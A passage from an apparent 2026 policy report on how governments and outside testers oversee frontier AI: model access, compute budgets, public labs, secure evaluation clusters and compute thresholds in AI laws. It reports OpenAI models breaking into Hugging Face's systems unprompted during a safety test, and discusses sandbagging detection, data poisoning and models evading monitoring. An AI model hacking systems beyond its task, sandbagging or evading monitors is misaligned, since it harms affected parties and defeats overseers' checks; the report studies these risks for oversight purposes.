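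During those weeks the institute still had its annual budget, its 100-odd technical staff and its priority on public supercomputers, but none of these could replace the missing models. Once a company had put a model on general sale, the institute could presumably use it as an ordinary customer, but that would be too late to influence the release, and it probably wouldn't get the special versions that developers give to government testers. It couldn't use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer, because Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations.

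So access was the binding limit for the institute that month. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary times, because it was short and involved one tester, and nobody has published a list of the tests the institute had to delay or cancel. Money and staff may also help a tester get access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers have more reason to invite a tester who can do that than one who runs a few standard benchmarks.

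Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. They suggest it also do work that depends less on early access, such as supporting British evaluation companies and researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing.

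A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, though, because the request came from the American government. Such a law would be more useful when a company is reluctant to share its models than when an allied government objects. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and if British law had required them to share their models while Washington asked them not to, they would have had to refuse one of the two governments. The American government has more power over them. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

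American agencies don't always get access either. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, water systems and other essential services, didn't have Anthropic's earlier Mythos model weeks after its release.

### What would free compute change?

If every tester received $5 million of free computing to spend on tokens or rented chips, some would benefit far more than others.

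The US centre would welcome it, since it equals half the centre's annual budget. The centre could repeat its tests many more times and study large open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. But it would soon run out of people to design the tests and interpret the results. It most needs money for staff, and then stable leadership with the freedom to publish. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute.

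The AI Security Institute would gain the least. It already has priority on public machines, and in September its problem was permission.

Non-profit testers such as METR and evaluation companies such as Apollo Research and EquiStamp seem to be limited first by access and then by money, although the evidence comes mainly from a few people who spoke to Axios. Free computing would let them afford some larger tests, but it wouldn't give them more time with a model or raise a developer's cap on requests. They also have less bargaining power than a government.

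Access could become even more important if testing has to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that the danger can now begin before release, because a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or in the developer's own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during a safety test, before any outside tester could have found the problem in a pre-release check. Outside testers can't buy access to a model at that stage, because it isn't a product yet, so they need the developer to give them access.

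University researchers would probably gain the most. With $5 million, a group could run long agent tests many times, or train two versions of a 70-billion-weight model that differ only in their data, at about $1 million each. Compute is the main limit on this kind of work, which is also why Obernolte wants to share public computing with academics. He worries that advanced research will otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. But the $5 million would not help researchers look inside a closed frontier model.

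## Would a public lab or public supercomputer close the gap?

Several governments already offer researchers free computing. Some proposals go much further and would have governments train their own frontier models. The phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, can mean either. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Some would build frontier models, some would test them, and some mainly aim to increase Europe's computing power.

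A government that wants better oversight could pay for three quite different things:

- A public lab would train frontier models, at a cost of tens of billions of euros.
- A shared research computer gives scientists and small companies free time on chips. Britain's cost hundreds of millions of pounds.
- An evaluation cluster is a small, heavily guarded set of chips on which government testers run other people's models. The rent for the chips would be a few million dollars a year, but the security costs far more.

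### A public lab that trains frontier models

*EU needs a CERN moment*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost of a European public lab at €30–35 billion. The Centre argues that private companies are best at building products, but that governments can set the direction of a technology. Its example is the smartphone, which Apple built on government-funded inventions such as GPS and the internet. Its longer proposal, *CERN for AI*, adds that the EU can't rely on foreign companies or on regulation alone to make AI trustworthy.

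*UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer in the world after the US government banned their use by foreign nationals. This supports the case for a public European lab, which could have kept its models running on its own chips. But a European company or a good open-weight model could offer similar protection, and a secure supply of models doesn't help a regulator find out what the American ones can do.

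The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a public lab would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, in at most five linked campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

- Each GB200 contains two GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them equal about 1 million H100s.
- At OpenAI's estimated cost of $16,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, they would cost about $16 billion a year.

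A fleet of that size would have roughly matched Meta's at the end of 2025, when Meta ranked fourth among the five leading developers. At this rate, the €30–35 billion would last two to three years, with nothing left for staff. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is larger than that sum.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a public lab would stay two or three generations behind unless private developers paused. It argues that an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, would be better. The prediction is hard to test, but Britain's experience suggests that even a fast public project can fall behind. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI went from concept to operation in under two years, between late 2023 and mid-2025, while comparable machines usually take three to five. But OpenAI's compute grew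 17-fold in the two years after the project began.

A public lab that trailed the frontier could still help with oversight. It could publish its training data and every intermediate version of its models, so that outsiders could trace a behaviour to its cause. No frontier developer offers this for its best model. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) for a single centre with CERN's independence and stability. Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", in which several countries would share the cost of a lab. Both ideas might produce good science, but researchers could study few of the newest dangerous abilities in a model two generations behind the frontier.

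### Which knowledge comes only from building models?

Some people argue that regulators cannot understand frontier models unless they can build them. This is partly true, but how true depends on what the regulator wants to know.

| Question | Best source of an answer | Would a public lab help? |
|---|---|---|
| How do changes in training affect behaviour? | Training several models that differ in one respect | Yes, though smaller models answer many such questions |
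| What goes wrong in a very large training run? | Running one, or hiring people who have | Yes |
| Did a company train its model as it said? | Records, interviews and inspections | Only by showing inspectors what to look for |
| Can a particular model help with a cyberattack? | Access to that model | Hardly at all |

Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, is a good reason to build models. To find out how many examples an attacker needs, researchers have to train models with different numbers of them and compare the results. Hazell reports that the AI Security Institute did a data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on Isambard-AI, so it didn't need a frontier lab's computers. But a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million chip-hours by the earlier estimate, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for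 more than seven years.

Testers can also learn from modifying models. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* describes a game in which one team from the institute challenged another to detect sandbagging. The researchers tried ten methods and found that current detection methods may be insufficient. The more effective ones needed deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. Testers can learn a lot about such methods by making a small model misbehave, but they still need the developer's permission to use them on a closed frontier model.

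A regulator can hire people who know things about large training runs that are hard to write down, such as which warning signs engineers take seriously and which shortcuts they take under pressure. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their knowledge will go out of date, so the institute has to keep hiring, and companies can usually pay more. But a few dozen experienced people cost tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with $16 billion for the public lab's chips.

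A public lab would learn very little about other developers' models by building its own. A regulator that suspects a developer of hiding a bad result needs that developer's records, and one that wants to know whether a new model can design a weapon has to test that model. Britain has done such tests without a public lab. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute lost its early access to American models that autumn, and a British frontier model wouldn't have replaced them.

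The argument is right about the science of training, but it is weak when applied to supervising particular companies. A regulator could get much of the scientific benefit by training small models, fine-tuning large ones and hiring from the industry.

### Can a state developer regulate its rivals?

A body that both trained and regulated frontier models would have the same conflict of interest that makes companies' own tests hard to trust. It would be under pressure to release its models on time, and it might be strict with competitors or lenient about a fault its own models shared. Companies would have good reason to fear that inspectors would pass their secrets to the state's engineers, so they would probably resist deep access even more than they do now.

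The US Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating it until Congress split them in 1974. A government could separate a public AI lab from its regulator from the start by giving them different leaders, budgets and computers. But the regulator would then have to get its technical knowledge from the lab by hiring its staff or reading its reports. Regulators can already hire from private companies, so separation removes part of the reason for building the lab.

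Britain has a milder version of the conflict. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also houses the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million effort to support British AI companies. According to DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the unit has formed partnerships with Anthropic and Cohere to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI. The institute tests Anthropic's models. Cosine, one of the companies the unit supports, is training what Hazell calls a frontier coding model, with delivery planned for late 2026. If the institute tests that model too, its department will have an interest in the result. The institute might still report candidly, but outsiders would find it easier to trust if it had separate control of its budget and publications.

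### Shared research computers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024. The National Science Foundation runs it, matching research projects with time on government supercomputers and with computing, models and data donated by companies. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, puts the pilot's capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100 chips. Projects could use this capacity only part of the time. Their total allocation was about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. Training Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute.

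Researchers want far more than this. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the end of the pilot's first year. CSET had counted about 3.3 million available hours, but some of those were hours on whole servers with several GPUs, so the shortage was smaller than the two totals suggest.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 projects, according to NSF. That month the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to run a permanent operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The award averages $7 million a year and mostly funds coordination, training and a central website, so it won't add much computing itself.

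NAIRR also depends on some of the companies that evaluators might want to criticise. In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among NAIRR's 26 outside partners. Their donations give researchers models and computing that NSF couldn't easily afford, but any of them can stop donating.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and a smaller cluster in Cambridge received a major upgrade in June 2026. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts investment in the two clusters at about £350 million by 2030. A GH200 contains a GPU similar to an H100, so Isambard-AI has about 0.3 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The government plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the whole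 resource twentyfold by 2030, which would raise it to about 6 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 level.

Researchers and companies can get time on Isambard-AI. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three open routes. Companies that the Sovereign AI Unit supports have a separate allowance, described in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

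| Route | Who can use it | GPU-hours per project | Value at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers new to AI supercomputers | Up to 10,000 | $25,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | $50,000 |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority areas of science | 50,000–1,400,000 | $125,000–$3.5 million |
| Sovereign AI | Companies backed by the fund | Up to 1,000,000 | $2.5 million |

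A university evaluator could do useful work through the Gateway route. With 10,000 chip-hours, the evaluator could run a trillion-weight open model on 16 chips for 26 days, or fine-tune all its weights on 200 chips for about two days. Getting time for a larger project would be harder. The priority areas in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* include nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies, but not safety evaluation, so the evaluator would have to present the work as AI-driven research.

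CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no computing time to allocate yet. The California Government Code provides for a 14-person consortium to plan the cluster, which the University of California would host if possible. The consortium must report on costs, management and rules for users by 1 January 2027, and then dissolve. That section of the code takes effect only once the legislature funds it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the consortium was still preparing its assessment of the state's computing resources and workforce on 1 December.

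The EU's plans are much larger. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories". In November 2026 she said that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is about as much as the lower estimate for the Centre for Future Generations' lab. But the gigafactories are computing centres, and a regulator would learn from them only if it reserved time on them and had models to test.

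### How much of their time goes to safety?

The AI Security Institute probably has the best arrangement, because the UK roadmap guarantees it a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource to allocate as it likes. The government doesn't say how large the share is. The institute uses Isambard-AI for everything from daily coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs, so a figure for its total use would overstate the computing time it spends on evaluation.

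The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects focused on safety. Its instructions for applicants favoured research on resisting attacks and on ensuring that models meet "safety guarantees" over work in medicine, education and other subjects. The programme has since become much broader. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects. One looks for security flaws in AI coding assistants, and another, the National Deep Inference Fabric, helps researchers study the internal workings of large models. The others concern farm pests, cancer treatment and a simulation in which AI systems untie knots. NSF chose these five as examples, so they don't reliably show what share of all projects concern safety.

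Besiroglu and colleagues make a good case for reserving more supercomputer time for safety research, which companies tend to neglect. Governments can also pay for this research without owning a supercomputer. The UK government says its AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers researchers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits.

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane made the better suggestion that NAIRR offer access to companies' models through a common API and let researchers use their computing allowances there. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute. The cost of training one model, about $9.5 million, would have covered five such studies for each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States. Tests cost much more now, but training costs have risen too. Anderljung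 and colleagues expected that persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step, and it still is for the deeper kinds of access.

### A small secure cluster for evaluation

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes CAISI+, an enlarged version of the US centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and its own cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, about 31 times as many GPUs as the largest proposed cluster would have.

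It would be enough for most tests in which the tester needs the weights. With 512 H100s, the centre could run 32 copies of a trillion-weight model, or fine-tune all the weights of two such models at once. At commercial prices, the chips would be cheap for a government:

- 128 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $2.8 million a year.
- 512 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $11.2 million a year.

The second figure is more than the US centre's annual appropriation of $10 million, but only about 7 per cent of the $155 million that the larger version of CAISI+ would cost to run. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a person, the technical staff would cost another $28–53 million. That leaves roughly $36–91 million a year for security, support staff and other costs.

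The cluster would be expensive to secure because it would hold the weights of frontier models and, for some tests, secret information about nuclear weapons, both of which foreign governments want to steal. The Federation therefore wants the core of the cluster to meet Security Level 5, which a RAND Corporation guide defines as protection against the most capable state attackers. It cites the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that no existing data centre or AI lab is secure enough, so the government would have to pay for research as well as construction.

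A rented GPU costs $2.50 an hour partly because the cloud company spreads the cost of its building, network and staff over many customers. An evaluation cluster couldn't share these as freely. The Federation wants its core to be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, so staff would have to carry models, software updates and results in and out under strict controls. The centre would also need guards, vetted technicians and hardware that nobody had tampered with in transit. Many of these costs are nearly the same for 128 chips as for 512, so protecting a small cluster costs much more per chip.

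The chips can account for only a small part of the $275 million set-up cost. If each cost $50,000 installed, 512 would cost about $26 million, so buying fewer would save little. The Federation instead proposes keeping only the most sensitive work in the secure core and running other tests at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The centre could start with the laboratories' classified computers while it built its own.

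Britain already has a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, that could match a 512-chip cluster with less than a tenth of its capacity, and the AI Security Institute may already get that much. But more than 350 projects were using the machine in January 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Few developers would want to put their most valuable weights on a computer that so many people use.

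Testing on the developer's own servers would avoid the risk of moving the weights and save the government most of the cost of a secure building. A government cluster would let testers keep their questions secret, work without a cap on requests, and repeat an experiment without telling the developer. These advantages matter most for nuclear and other classified tests. For ordinary tests of coding or cyberattacks, they probably don't justify $155 million unless developers consistently refuse to give good access on their own machines.

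The developer also has to agree to send the weights. The Federation recommends that the White House study whether the government needs a legal power to require access. Without such a power or a voluntary agreement, CAISI+ could use its computer to test only open-weight models.

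## How do compute thresholds decide which models are regulated?

Any law that puts duties on frontier developers, such as letting a government test their models, has to define which models and developers it covers. The EU, California and New York all rely partly on a compute threshold. A developer estimates how many FLOP a training run will take, and if the total exceeds a fixed number, the developer has to notify a regulator, publish safety documents or test the model. To check the estimate, a regulator needs other evidence, such as the records of the company that rented out the chips.

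### Estimating the FLOP in a training run

The standard approximation is:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

When a model processes a token, it uses each parameter, or weight, in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per weight.

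Suppose that a developer plans to train a model with 120 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 2 per cent less data would bring it just below. The developer can calculate this months before training starts, because it needs both numbers to know how much hardware to book. It can also check the answer against the hardware. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 5,000 H100s would finish the run in about 58 days. At OpenAI's estimated 2025 cost of $1.80 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $12.5 million, compared with about $125 million for a run at California's threshold of 10^26.

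The formula assumes that every weight processes every token of a fixed set of text, but modern training often works differently. Many large models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the weights, so the calculation should count only the weights used for each token. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion of them for each token, training it on 14 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the total number of weights would overestimate the compute by a factor of 20.

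Reinforcement learning adds operations that the formula misses. In this later stage, the model attempts problems and the training algorithm reinforces what worked. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes another six. If the 120-billion-weight model generated 3 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, the total would rise by 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or almost 30 per cent.

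Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. A model with 200 billion weights would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, this compute counts towards the training total. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, explicitly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so two developers could count the compute for the same project differently.

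Compute thresholds must specify whose compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. A start-up might download a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tune it with very little additional compute. In California it would not become a "frontier developer", because the definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. These rules protect small companies, but they don't match the risk very well, because a little fine-tuning can remove most of a model's safeguards.

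### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model, and a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
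| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training runs and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is not dangerous despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold without new legislation. Once the presumption applies, the developer has to evaluate the model and assess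 and reduce its risks, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains.

California's requirements apply earlier but are lighter. SB 53 covers anyone who has begun training a model that they intend to take past 10^26 operations. Developers have to publish a transparency report on their website when or before they release a new model above that threshold, according to the National Law Review. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no standard for these documents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, but crossing the threshold doesn't trigger an independent test.

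New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. One remaining difference is its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, while the deadlines in California and the EU's code of practice depend on how serious the incident is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

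Courts or Congress could block all three state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

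California is planning stricter rules. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

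The United States had a national threshold for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A month later, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above that line, so the order may never have applied to a finished model.

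### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use compute as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, such as an evaluation and a risk assessment, and the results should determine what the developer has to do. They don't claim that 10^25 FLOP is dangerous in itself.

Compute is well suited to this limited purpose. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The calculation takes minutes and requires no access to the weights. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million, so students, most universities and most start-ups fall below the threshold.

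A compute threshold will sometimes catch harmless models. This matters little if the first duty is to send the regulator a form, but it matters more if crossing the threshold triggers expensive tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Banning every model above a compute threshold, for example, would go far beyond the filtering that Heim and Koessler propose.

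David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a compute threshold can do harm even as a filter if it is set too low. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection in November, arguing that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

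The burden on a company just above 10^25 looks modest now. The most basic outside audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000–$600,000, would cost 2 to 5 per cent as much as the training run. But Sacks has a point about the future, because training gets cheaper every year and more companies will cross the threshold. Lawmakers could keep the lower threshold and exempt companies with little revenue, as California does for its stricter duties.

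Safety advocates had a different objection to the same draft. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Frontier models that fall below 10^26

The case for California's threshold of 10^26 operations weakened on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning.

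SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model below its compute threshold. This exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even though some of them were among the best in the world. A few others may have been above the threshold, and a single one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer that has to publish a safety framework. So the law can still cover the company, but its definition of a frontier model no longer matches the most capable models very well.

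The disclosure also weakens the claim that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. If some of the best models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, they exceed the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill by a factor of less than ten, not a hundred. That threshold would cover models, such as Anthropic's own, that California's threshold misses.

Outsiders went wrong partly because they had to work backwards from a model's price, its speed and the chips its developer probably owned. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then cut his guess to about a quarter of that after Kaplan's article. He had assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. He now thinks it used 16-bit numbers on half as many chips, and each of these two changes roughly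 halved his estimate. A regulator that relied on such guesses could easily misjudge whether a model is above the threshold.

Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic contacted in March 2025 to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The company added that future models would be much bigger. Most of the models it released in 2026 still hadn't reached 10^26, although Kaplan gives no figure for any single model and outsiders can't check the claim without the company's records.

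### How far a fixed line drifts

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms, more than extra compute, have driven the recent growth in what models can do, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the effect of better algorithms. They combined the results of many benchmarks into one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Developers, they estimated, need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. If that rate holds, the compute needed after *t* years is:

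**Compute needed = original compute ÷ 6^t**

After two years, the compute needed to match a given model is 36 times lower. A developer could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2024 with about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

The largest training runs have grown in the meantime, by about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI. So a fixed line drifts in two ways. It increasingly misses models that would have been above it when the law was written, and it increasingly catches models that are nowhere near the frontier. Correcting one problem makes the other worse:

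| What the line should catch | Where a 10^26 line from December 2024 should be in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models at least as capable as a 10^26 model was in 2024 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Models as close to the largest training run as before | 2.5 × 10^27 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 900, so a lawmaker has to decide what the threshold is for. If a certain ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. But it can't keep falling for long. After four years, the same level of ability would take less than 10^23 FLOP, which costs under $100,000 at the prices used above, and the law would apply to university groups. If the aim is to watch for abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier, but then models that the law no longer covers will gain the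 older dangerous abilities.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. If the rate were threefold a year, the two-year drift would be ninefold. The rate is also an average, and it may differ between large and small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a sparse design saves only about 10 per cent of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If such improvements are common, small developers will catch up more slowly than the formula suggests. Frontier developers, whose models are falling below the threshold, would still get the full benefit.

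### Ability that training compute doesn't measure

A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more compute on each answer. None of the thresholds includes this inference compute. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and let it write a hundred times as much reasoning before it answers. This might raise its score on hard problems a great deal without changing its legal status.

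Comparisons of older models show that the main stage of training predicts ability only loosely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index, below the 149 for o3, which predicted text less well but had been trained to reason at length. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. An accurate count of training compute would include it, but the simple formula leaves it out.

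Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities at much lower cost:

- The teacher, with 200 billion active weights, uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens.
- A student with 30 billion weights uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to learn from them.

The total of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP is well below both thresholds, even if training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the student in this example would cost less than $4 million, including the cost of generating the teacher's text, so that rule would not have covered it either.

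### Thresholds that move

Regulators could update the threshold. The Commission already has the power to do so, and California's technology department has to review its definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the regulator instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, they expected only about 14 to 16 new models a year to qualify. The forecast relies on public estimates of training compute, so if those are as inflated for other companies as Kaplan says they are for Claude, the real numbers will be lower.

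The difference matters to a regulator with few testers. Basic audits of 103 to 306 models would cost $31–184 million in total. Auditing 14 to 16 models a year would cost about $4–10 million a year, and the top of that range still equals the US centre's whole appropriation.

Under a relative threshold, however, one company's huge training run can exempt its competitors' models from the law. If Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is right, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and some of the Claude models that Kaplan describes might fall below it because Anthropic trained them efficiently. Developers also couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would cover them, since that would depend on how much compute their rivals had used by the time training finished.

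In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as extra compute, so a limit based on it would go out of date more slowly than one based on FLOP. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that developers would respond to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured abilities.

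### Tests of ability

Regulating models according to what they can do would be more direct. A supporter of this approach would say that the public's interest is in whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, not in how much computation went into it. Kaplan favours combining tests of a model's final abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors. He also wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal processes.

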